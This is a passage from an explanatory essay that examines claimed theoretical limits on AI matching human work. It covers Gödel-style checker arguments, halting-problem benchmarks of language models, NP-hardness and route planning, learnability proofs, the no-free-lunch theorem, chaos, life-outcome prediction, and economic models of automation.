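| "Not well-behaved" | Stops | No |
| "Don't know" | Stops | A has made no claim |

If A is accurate, it has to answer "don't know", and the program stops. Suppose Mara, an engineer, trusts A. She can work through these three cases and conclude that the program is well-behaved. She has solved a problem that A cannot, so A does not have human-level reasoning.

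This simple version assumes that A always finishes and never answers at random. The full version needs neither assumption. Its `Gödel_program` takes two inputs, the text of a program P and a step-by-step record of A at work on P. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict "well-behaved", `Gödel_program` runs P on the same two inputs and returns P's output with the word "Not" in front. Otherwise it stops. When A is accurate, any P with such a record must stop, so `Gödel_program` always stops too. But if A could ever certify `Gödel_program` itself, somebody could run it on its own text and the record of that verdict, and its output would have to differ from itself. So an accurate A has no chance of certifying it.

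Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result, with some conditions on A, to the same range of properties as Rice's theorem, such as whether a program ever does something from a list of harmful actions. They also prove a version with a deadline. For any number of steps T, there is a program that a trusting person can briefly prove will not stop within T steps, although A needs almost T steps to give that answer.

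Allowing A to be uncertain doesn't avoid the problem either. In their version for calibrated systems, A may answer at random, but if it answers "halts" with some probability *p* above zero, the real probability that the program halts must be within 0.25 of *p*.

They then construct a program that repeatedly runs A on itself to estimate whether *p* is above one half. The program loops forever if the estimate is above one half and stops if it is below. The estimate is right at least 99 percent of the time, so the program would halt at most 1 percent of the time if *p* were 0.8, and at least 99 percent of the time if *p* were 0.3. Both figures differ from *p* by much more than 0.25. A value of exactly one half also fails, because the estimation would then rarely finish. The only remaining possibility is that A never answers "halts", although the program halts with probability at least 0.99.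 A person who trusts A to be calibrated can prove this.

### Would the same trap work on a person?

Mara's advantage over A depends on her unproved assumption that A is accurate. A second checker, B, could make the same assumption and certify the program with the same proof. A cannot safely do so, because the program reverses A's verdict but ignores Mara's and B's.

Panigrahy and Sharan consider training an improved system to solve the program that defeated the old one, and correctly point out that the improved system will have a hard program of its own. If a company combines A and B, the pair also counts as a single system with a hard program. But each program defeats the system it was written for, and their theorem does not provide one that defeats every machine. Turing's remark about beating only one machine at a time applies here too.

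Something similar can happen to Mara if a program shows her the question "Will this program stop?" The program loops forever if she clicks "yes" and stops if she clicks anything else or does nothing until five o'clock. If Mara never gives a wrong answer, she cannot click "yes". Her colleague Tom, who trusts her never to be wrong, can conclude that the program will stop. Mara can work this out too, but entering the answer would make it false. By the same three definitions, Mara is accurate and trusted but does not have human-level reasoning.

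The theorem covers only programs, so Mara's case is an analogy unless a program could reproduce her reasoning. The analogy does suggest that the trouble comes from having one's verdict reversed, whether one is a person or a machine. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the one that Lucas and Penrose wanted, and say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

The theorem's definitions are also much stricter than an employer's standards. An accurate system must be right every time it answers, over an unlimited range of cases. A system with human-level reasoning must be able to solve every case that any person can provably solve, which no individual worker can do. If a company accepts occasional mistakes from a machine, as it does from its staff, the theorem does not prevent the machine from matching the staff's performance. Turing made the general point in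 a 1947 lecture, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

The theorem matters more where a mistake would do serious harm, such as in software that controls an aircraft. A company might reasonably want a checker that is never wrong about such software, but it has to accept that the checker will sometimes return "don't know".

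### How often do such programs turn up?

To find out how common the hard cases are, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) counted all possible programs for a common type of Turing machine, whose tape has an end on the left. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, they present a fast method that settles the halting problem for a share of programs that approaches 100 percent as programs get larger.

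The reason for this is trivial. Nearly all randomly chosen programs soon run the machine off the end of its tape, which stops the computation. This method fails if the tape has no end. In that case, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee an easy answer for only about 13.5 percent of programs, those that contain no instruction to halt. They compare the situation to counting every possible text in C++, most of which would contain errors that prevent them from running. Programmers do not choose their programs at random, so a count like this has little bearing on their work.

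Tests on programs that people have collected are more useful. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 programs from a 2025 competition for software-checking tools and asked whether each one would stop on all inputs. The programs ranged from artificial test cases to real-world code. To penalize overconfidence, the scoring gave a model 2 points for correctly answering that a program always stops, deducted 32 if that answer was wrong, and gave zero for "unknown".

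The researchers sampled ten answers for each program and recorded "unknown" if the answers disagreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the competition, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. Answers disagreed on only 3 percent of programs for GPT-5 and 8 percent for Claude. So these models, both from 2025, usually reached a verdict on a problem that no method can solve in general.

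Every program in the competition comes with a known correct answer, so the collection leaves out the hard cases that nobody has been able to settle. It is therefore a poor guide to how many such programs exist, but this is less of a problem for a comparison with human workers, who could not have settled them either.

The models' mistakes also had little to do with Gödel. Sultan and colleagues found that GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several strands of work at the same time, and that it made almost none on simpler loops. All the models did worse on longer programs, and they were much better at giving the right verdict than at justifying it. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, it had to describe an endless path through the code, and only 41 percent of its descriptions passed an automatic check. None of these failures requires a program with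 a copy of GPT-5 inside it, so they look like limits of a method or of scientific and engineering pace.

Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, a little speculatively, that programs which refer back to the AI system may become more plausible as systems become more general. A company might well use a model to check software that calls the same model, but it would have no reason to make that software do the opposite of whatever the model predicts. Attackers are the people most likely to write such a program. An attacker with a copy of the company's checker could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does damage only if the verdict is "harmless".

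An accurate checker would not certify that program, and the company can refuse to run uncertified programs. This will also rule out some harmless programs, which costs money but is a familiar kind of caution. If the only worry is that a program might run forever, the company can shut it down after an hour.

Real computers also differ from the ones in the theorem, which have unlimited memory. With a fixed amount of memory and no new input, a program must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. A checker with enough time and memory could therefore always determine whether a program stops by following it until it either stops or repeats a state. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, and 300 bits already have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. For real computers, the obstacle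 to checking every program is therefore the amount of time and memory required.

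## Is human-level performance too hard to compute or to learn?

Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if it can be solved in theory, but the computation needed grows so fast with the problem's size that large cases would take too long to solve. There are two arguments that this limits AI. One is that human work contains problems no computer can solve fast enough. The other is that even if a program that could do the work exists, no machine could learn it from examples in a reasonable time.

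### How costs grow

Suppose one method takes n³ steps on a problem of size n, and another takes 2ⁿ. The first cost is *polynomial*, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The second is *exponential*, because n is in the exponent. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need these times:

| Size n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
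| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A computer 1,000 times faster would barely help with the exponential method. In the same time, it could solve a problem ten times as large with the n³ method, but with the 2ⁿ method it could only increase the problem size from 50 to 60.

### Delivery routes and P versus NP

Finding the shortest route for a van that has to leave a depot, make 20 deliveries and return is an example of the travelling salesman problem. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ different round trips, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 39 years.

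In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method. The best way to finish a route depends on where the van is and which stops remain, but not on the order of the earlier stops, so a computer can work out each combination once and reuse the answer. This cuts the time for 20 stops to under half a second. But the running time still grows roughly as n² × 2ⁿ for n stops, so 60 stops would take about 130,000 years.

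Nobody has found a method that is efficient, meaning polynomial-time, for every set of stops, and the difficulty seems not to be specific to routing. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class for which a computer can check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a route of at most 80 kilometres?" is in NP, because a computer can quickly add up the legs of a suggested route. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, and finding the shortest route is NP-hard. A fast route planner that always found the shortest route could therefore also find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, or colour a map with three colours, whenever a solution exists.

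Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no efficient method exists for any NP-hard problem. But nobody has proved it, so barriers based on NP-hardness depend on an unproven assumption. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. But another complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson, felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

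Aaronson was reacting to results that included AI proofs, from Anthropic and OpenAI, of an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the theorem covers only calculations built from additions and multiplications. Ordinary computers can do more than that, so the theorem doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP.

### What NP-hardness means for a depot

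Delivery companies can still plan their routes even if P ≠ NP, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Every efficient method would then have to fail on some sets of stops, but those need not include the ones a company faces on a given day.

In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues proved that a particular route through 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, so they obviously did not check each one. Methods of this kind work on the problem from two sides:

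1. One program finds a good route by starting with any route and repeatedly improving it, for example by reconnecting two legs that cross.
2. Another program solves an easier version of the problem with some of the rules left out, such as the rule that the route must be a single loop. Since every real route is also allowed in the easier version, no real route can be shorter than its answer.
3. The second program puts back some of the missing rules, or splits the problem into cases, which pushes this minimum up.
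4. When the minimum equals the length of the best route found, that route must be the shortest.

Even when the best route found is longer than the proven minimum, the gap between them is useful. If a depot's route is 101 kilometres and the proven minimum is 100, the route is at most 1 percent too long. Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist, has found a tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world that is known to be less than 0.05 percent longer than the shortest. That is more than good enough for a delivery company, since one red light would delay the driver more than the extra distance.

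Real depots also have to plan for several vans, limited space in each and customers who are at home only at certain hours. Exact methods are often impractical beyond a few hundred customers, but companies can use approximate ones. There is no evidence that people can reliably find the shortest route through hundreds of stops, so NP-hardness is no reason to expect a machine to plan worse routes than a human dispatcher.

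Some problems are also hard in the usual case. People who design codes choose problems that are hard for almost every key, and nearly breaking a code may be worthless. So whether NP-hardness matters depends on which cases turn up and how good an answer has to be. Fortnow similarly thinks P ≠ NP could be true even if programs work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

### The best known method and the best possible one

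A task can also look intractable because people have only tried poor methods. Showing that it is intractable requires proving a *lower bound*, a minimum amount of computation that any method needs. Linear programming shows how much harder a task can look than it is.

A linear program is a problem of finding the quantities that make some total as large or as small as possible within given limits, where the total and the limits involve only weighted sums of those quantities. For example, a company might need to decide how many parcels to send from each warehouse to each town to minimize its total cost. Route planners also use linear programs to calculate the minimum in step 2 above.

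The traditional way to solve them is the simplex method. The permitted plans form a many-sided solid, usually in far more than three dimensions, and one of its corners is a best plan. The method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the plan. It is fast in practice, but *Strong polynomiality of the simplex method for totally unimodular linear programming problems* (2017) notes that it takes exponentially many steps in some special cases.

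In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different approach, the ellipsoid method, always solves linear programs in polynomial time, so those cases didn't show that the problem itself was intractable. However, the ellipsoid method's number of arithmetic steps grows with the number of digits in the data. Researchers wanted a *strongly polynomial* method, whose number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. In 2024 this was still an open problem, and *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) solved it only for programs with at most two non-zero entries in every row, or in every column. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs, which its AI had found.

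OpenAI released a second result the same day, about the simplex method itself. Its AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which was that the number of edges needed to get from any corner of such a solid to any other is at most polynomial. Some solids have corners so far apart that any simplex method that moves only between exact corners will need more than polynomially many steps. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture.

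This is a proven limit of one method, but other methods solve the problem efficiently. The limit also has little practical effect. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts says the smallest solid in the construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. She adds that real simplex programs use tricks such as slightly changing the constraints, and that she and her colleagues had already proved that versions that do this run in polynomial time.

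Sometimes the best known method turns out to be the best possible. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications. Google DeepMind reduced the exponent to below 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October. At 2.25, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that someone might prove 2.25 optimal. In November OpenAI proved it optimal for methods that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A method that works on individual bits might still do better.

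Many other lower bounds depend on an unproven hypothesis, which could turn out to be false. In one puzzle, there are n switches and a list of rules that each mention at most three of them, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". The task is to find a setting of the switches that obeys every rule. With 100 switches, there are about 10³⁰ settings (*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, 2026). Around 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that the time needed to solve this puzzle must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of δn, for some fixed δ above zero. Other researchers used it to derive hundreds, perhaps thousands, of lower bounds.

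In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted it, told AFP he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). The disproofs do not make the switch problem easy. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), neither algorithm is meant to be run, and the stated bound for one of them beats trying every setting only when the number of rules has thousands of digits. Many of the old lower bounds can also survive in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to base these weaker bounds on an older, more modest hypothesis that is still plausible.

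### Could a machine learn to behave like a person?

The second argument for a ceiling applies even if human thinking is a kind of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that learning humanlike behaviour from data is intractable. If they are right, people and machines could differ even though both face NP-hard problems, because engineers would have to find a way to give machines an ability that people already have.

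The proof concerns an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions and can draw samples of human behaviour at will. Each sample is a pair, a situation *s* and what a person did in it. The samples come from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

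Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set of behaviours that would be humanlike in situation *s*, and *n* measures the size of the situation. The fraction is the success rate of a random choice. If 5 of 100 behaviours would be humanlike, a random choice succeeds 5 percent of the time, and A has to do better by a margin ε(n). This margin may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than at a polynomial rate. The learning method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than at a polynomial rate.

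This is a very low standard, so a proof that nobody could meet it would be a strong result. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

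Now suppose that a fast learning method for human behaviour exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that it would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. With two possible labels, a random choice is right half the time.
2. Run the learning method on the samples.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. If the program is right 60 percent of the time, for instance, it should get about 600 out of 1,000, and a coin would almost never get that many.
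4. If the program beats the coin, a good program exists, so the first possibility is true. If no program beats the coin after many attempts, the second is almost certainly true.

The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe that is impossible, and if they are right, the learning method is impossible too. The result depends on that assumption, as do other results based on NP-hardness, but few people would reject it for that reason.

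### Whose behaviour is in the data?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in the first step. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem can come from any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those samples and so not solve the NP-hard problem. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn from *every* such distribution. Researchers have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable patterns cannot be learned efficiently.

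Route planning is NP-hard in general, but the depot could make the same mistake by concluding that nobody can plan Tuesday's deliveries. Human behaviour is also one case, or one family of cases, and it has a lot of structure. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess, which rules out most of the ways moves could depend on positions.

Guerzhoy also shows that nothing in the proof's mathematics is specific to people. It would equally show that machines can't feasibly learn to name the objects in ImageNet's photographs, which they learned to do years ago, or even to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than a middle grey. Success on photographs of a limited size doesn't strictly refute intractability, which is about how the required computation grows with the size of the input. But an employer's tasks are of limited size too, so intractability wouldn't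 rule out learning them either.

One might repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains patterns as hard to learn as the artificial ones. Guerzhoy mentions cryptographic functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that a learner has no regularity to find. People could presumably compute one with pen and paper, since they can follow almost any procedure that way. But they would have to write down the intermediate steps, and a machine could learn much more easily from samples that included them. If someone hid the steps and the secret key, the learner would fail, but only because it lacked that information. Scrambling is also an odd example of work that machines can't do, since existing software already does it.

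Guerzhoy acknowledges that he does not prove human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and Guest still maintained in 2026 that AI systems cannot reliably approximate human thinking across all domains. That may be true, but the theorem does not prove it. Existing language models are evidence against the broadest reading of the theorem, because their replies in conversation are humanlike far more often than randomly chosen text would be. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can match a good worker, which is a far higher standard than the one in the proof.

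### No free lunch

People also sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, as a limit on all machine learning. According to the theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases if you average over every possible pattern in the data.

Suppose a depot wants to predict whether customers will be at home. It records ten yes-or-no facts about each delivery, such as whether it is a weekday, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of delivery. Suppose also that the customer is either always in or always out for each kind. The depot has seen 1,000 kinds and has to predict the other 24. There are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways to fill in the missing answers, and the customer is at home in half of them for any given unseen kind. If all these ways are equally likely, every method of prediction is right about the unseen kinds half the time on average.

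An experienced driver would also be right half the time. If the theorem showed that machines couldn't do this work, it would show that people couldn't either.

Learning is useless here because every pattern is assumed to be equally likely, which is a very strange assumption about customers. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for who is at home. In any given programming language, fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of them, or less than one in 2⁹²³, can be written as programs of at most 100 bits. Almost all the rest have no pattern that can be described briefly. "People with jobs are usually out on weekday mornings" is one of the few rules that do have a short description, as are most of the regularities that people use at work.

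A learning method does well when its *inductive bias*, its built-in assumptions about which patterns are likely, suits the data. Convolutional networks, the kind that first did well on ImageNet, apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. This works because a dog looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. The same assumption would be useless for pictures whose pixels had been randomly shuffled.

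Guerzhoy grants that we may never find a good inductive bias for a machine with the full range of human abilities. If one design fails, such as the transformer behind today's language models, the limit could be in that design. To show that every learner must fail, someone would need evidence about the patterns in human work, because a theorem that averages over all possible worlds cannot provide it.

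## Which limits lie in the task or the world, not in the machine?

A customer who works from home may slip out for milk just as the delivery van arrives. Nothing in the depot's records indicates that she will be out, so neither an experienced driver nor any learning method can predict it from those records. Limits like this one can be permanent, but they apply to people as well as machines. This section covers them because people often count them as evidence against machines.

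### Why forecasts run out

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose a weather service has a perfect model of the atmosphere, but the error in its temperature forecast doubles every two days, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. (The figures are invented.) If the service knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, the error after t days is

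0.1 × 2^(t/2) degrees,

which reaches 3.2 degrees after five doublings, or 10 days. Better instruments push that date back:

| Error in today's measurement | Days until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 10.0 |
| 0.01 degrees | 16.6 |
| 0.001 degrees | 23.3 |
| 0.0001 degrees | 29.9 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision extends the forecast by 6.6 days, because the error doubles every two days and a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. To forecast 60 days ahead, the service would have to know today's temperature to within three billionths of a degree. A machine with better instruments or a better model can beat a human forecaster, perhaps by a lot, but it still needs roughly ten times the precision for every extra week.

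The limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast applies to particular days. A shop can still decide years ahead whether to stock more coats in January than in July, because averages can be steady even when individual days vary.

### Learning a system from its data alone

The weather service had the right model, but a learner may have only data. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) examines what such a learner can find out. In the paper's set-up, an unknown rule F moves a system from each state x to the next state, F(x). The learner can have any number of pairs of x and F(x). It has to find the system's *Koopman spectrum*, roughly a list of the rates at which patterns in the system repeat, grow or fade. For Arctic sea ice, the list would include the yearly cycle of freezing and melting and the slow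 decline over decades.

A mathematical proof shows that for some well-studied families of systems, no deterministic method that simply takes in more and more data will settle on the right answer for every member. A method that makes random choices cannot guarantee more than a 50 percent chance of doing so. One of these families consists of continuous, reversible motions of a disc that preserve area, like an idealised system without friction.

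The proof constructs an opponent that can always alter the system so that it still fits the finite data the method has used so far but has a different answer. For example, the average energy of such a system may eventually settle, but no single rule determines how long that takes. A learner that has seen a steady average for a million readings can't tell whether it is about to drift. The result holds for any type of computer, and a scientist with the same readings couldn't tell either, because the readings fit both a system whose average stays steady and one whose average drifts.

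Extra knowledge can remove the obstacle. If the learner knows that the system preserves area or volume, and also knows how far apart F can send two nearby states, one of Colbrook and colleagues' methods always converges and gives error bounds along the way. Even without this knowledge, a learner can succeed for every continuous system by taking three limits in turn, first letting the number of readings grow without end, then the number of quantities measured, and finally tightening the tolerance. This works only in theory, because nobody can take infinitely many readings. Still, The Brighter Side's *Scientists reveal limits of AI* overstates the limits when it reports that some of these problems are out of reach even with infinite data.

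Studying the limits also led to better forecasts. Colbrook and colleagues applied their method to monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice and tested it on data from 2012 to 2020. For forecasts more than a month ahead, it predicted which areas would be open water better than both IceNet, a deep learning system, and SEAS5, a leading physical model. It trained on a laptop in under a second, while IceNet needed more than a day on a graphics processor. Chaos and noisy measurements still limit how far ahead anyone can predict the ice, but the earlier systems had evidently not reached that limit.

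### Predicting how a child's life will go

Some employers want predictions about people, such as which families will need help. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested how well researchers could make such predictions (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). They gave 160 teams data from a study that had followed US children from birth. The data covered 4,242 families, with almost 13,000 variables for each, up to about the child's ninth birthday.

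The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

The score was

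R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was √0.8, or 89 percent, of the error from guessing the average for everyone. A simple benchmark model with four variables did almost as well.

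Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. Very different methods tended to go wrong about the same children. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the data lacked something important. The teams may also have had too few examples, because they all learned from the same two thousand or so families, which is very few for 13,000 variables. Adding families would fix that shortage, but it would not supply facts that the survey never recorded.

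To find out what was missing, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families in depth for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. They concluded that we should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. For instance, if a father falls ill when his daughter is 13, a file that ends when she is nine may contain no sign of it. A caseworker who visited the family the year he fell ill would have more information than any of the 160 models, but so would a model that received her notes.

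### Bodies, materials and waiting

Physical limits can also restrict how much better decisions help. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide production into a physical part, which needs bodies, equipment or presence, and an intelligence part, which someone could do remotely. They argue that intelligence *saturates*, meaning that with a fixed amount of physical input, each further improvement in intelligence adds less. For example, a baseball batter with an infinitely fast brain would still miss the balls his arms could not reach.

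They express this with a standard economic formula:

Y = [τPʳ + (1 − τ)Iʳ]^(1/r).

Here *Y* is total output, *P* is the output of the physical part, *I* is the output of the intelligence part, τ is the weight of the physical part, and *r* describes how easily one part can replace the other. To see how much depends on *r*, fix *P* at 1, set τ to one half and let *I* grow:

| Intelligence output *I* | Total output if r = −1 | Total output if r = ½ |
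|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 |

When *r* is negative, the two parts are complements, and output has a ceiling no matter how much intelligence is added. For *r* = −1, the ceiling is 2. When *r* is positive, the parts are substitutes, and output grows without limit. Kording and Marinescu think complements are more realistic. They take their value of *r* from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in manufacturing, which is a reasonable stand-in but not a direct measurement of how easily one part replaces the other.

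Their evidence for saturation is mixed. They cite a survey from late 2024 in which generative AI saved its users 5.4 percent of their working time, or 1.4 percent across all workers. Saturation could explain such small savings, but so could weak models or slow adoption. They also cite a study of gifted children that rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQ scores were too low. This is a reason for caution about IQ tests, but it is weak evidence about minds far outside the human range.

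The argument that physical processes impose delays is stronger. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* reports that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. New treatments also need trials on people, who do not fall ill or recover any faster when researchers are more capable.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days, even though he runs Anthropic and so has an interest in high hopes for AI. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In biology, cells take days or weeks to grow, and experiments on people often take years.

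He differs from Kording and Marinescu over what happens later. In his view, other inputs limit intelligence at first, but over time intelligence reduces the need for them. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for design and paperwork and six for three two-year rounds of trials. Infinitely fast thinking removes only the first four years. But if better laboratory models also make two of the rounds unnecessary, the total falls to two years. Researchers can also test many drugs in parallel, which speeds up the field without shortening any one trial.

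Amodei thinks that intelligence has been the scarce input for biology's most important discoveries. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He admits he is guessing, but thinks powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years in one. One slow discovery does not show how many others need only a clever idea.

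The same disagreement arises over robots. Kording and Marinescu note that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, far more slowly than the price of AI. A reader of Kording's newsletter post *Intelligence saturation* replied that if robots are held back mainly by a lack of intelligence rather than by their hardware, better AI should speed up robotics too. Kording and Marinescu's formula allows for this, since they accept that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. But then the ceiling would rise over time, and the limit their argument sets on much physical work would be a matter of pace.

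Some tasks require waiting. To find out directly whether a hip implant lasts 20 years, someone has to wait 20 years. A machine could look for early signs of wear that predict the result, but so could a surgeon, and neither can be sure the signs are reliable until some implants have been in use that long.

### Work for which people are wanted

Even a machine that met every physical requirement might not get the work. The economist Daniel Susskind considers a world in which machines do every economically useful task more productively than people. He gives three reasons some tasks would still go to people and sees a weakness in each.

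He calls the first reason *general equilibrium limits*, and it rests on comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can review 60 contracts or pack 30 boxes, while a person can review one contract or pack 10 boxes. The machine is better at both, but packing 10 boxes would take it 20 minutes, enough time to review 20 contracts. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the person to pack.

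This protects the task but not the wage. If machine time costs $3 an hour, packing ten boxes by machine costs $1, so nobody will pay a person who packs ten boxes an hour more than $1 an hour. Susskind himself makes the general point that the tasks people keep will not necessarily pay enough to live on.

*Preference limits* arise when customers want a person to do the work. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet people still watch human tournaments. If a task is defined by its result, the result these spectators want is a contest between people rather than the best possible move, and a machine cannot supply that at any level of skill. Susskind also mentions hand-made furniture and the dying patient who wants someone to feel her suffering as well as understand it.

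Such preferences may be narrower than workers hope. People used to see a friendly cashier or accountant as part of the service, but many now use automated checkouts and tax software because they mostly wanted to pay for their shopping or file a tax return. Tastes can also change if machines become much better or cheaper.

*Moral limits* apply where people think a human ought to do the task, such as sentencing a criminal or deciding to fire a weapon. Some think only a person can be responsible for the decision, and others think judging someone requires a shared human nature. How long such a limit lasts depends on the reason for it. If people want human judges because they expect fairer verdicts, a sufficiently fair machine would remove the objection, but no technical progress will remove the objection that a machine has no right to pass sentence, however fair it is.

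Chaos and slow clinical trials limit people and machines alike. Preferences and moral rules do distinguish between the two, but on the basis of who is acceptable for the work rather than who is able to do it, and a society can revise them.

### How much work must remain?

Whether people can still earn a good living depends on how many tasks are never automated and how quickly the rest are. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study this with a model that breaks all work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs for each task. At any time, machines and people can both do the tasks below a certain frontier of complexity, but only people can do those above it. The frontier advances exponentially, in line with past growth in computing power.

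The outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh call the case where they do *bounded*, and support this possibility by noting that a human brain has finite computing power. In this case, automation reaches the hardest human task at a definite date, after which machines can do all human work. This takes either 20 years or 5 in their simulations, a range based on a 2023 estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Output grows much faster than today, but wages collapse to what a machine earns for the same work.

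The collapse comes before machines can do the last task. As the frontier advances, people crowd into the tasks that remain, until an extra worker there is worth no more than an extra machine elsewhere. In the model this happens once

(share of tasks that machines can do) / (share that only people can do) ≥ K/L,

where *K* is the amount of capital, which includes the machines, and *L* is the amount of labour. If there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, people lose their scarcity value when machines can do 10 out of every 11 tasks. In the five-year simulation, wages collapse after about three years.

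In the *unbounded* case, there is always some harder task that only people can do, though the share of such tasks keeps shrinking. Wages then depend on a race between automation and investment. New machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but only if the economy builds them quickly enough. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give these long-run results:

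| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that only people can do | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 12% | 12% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

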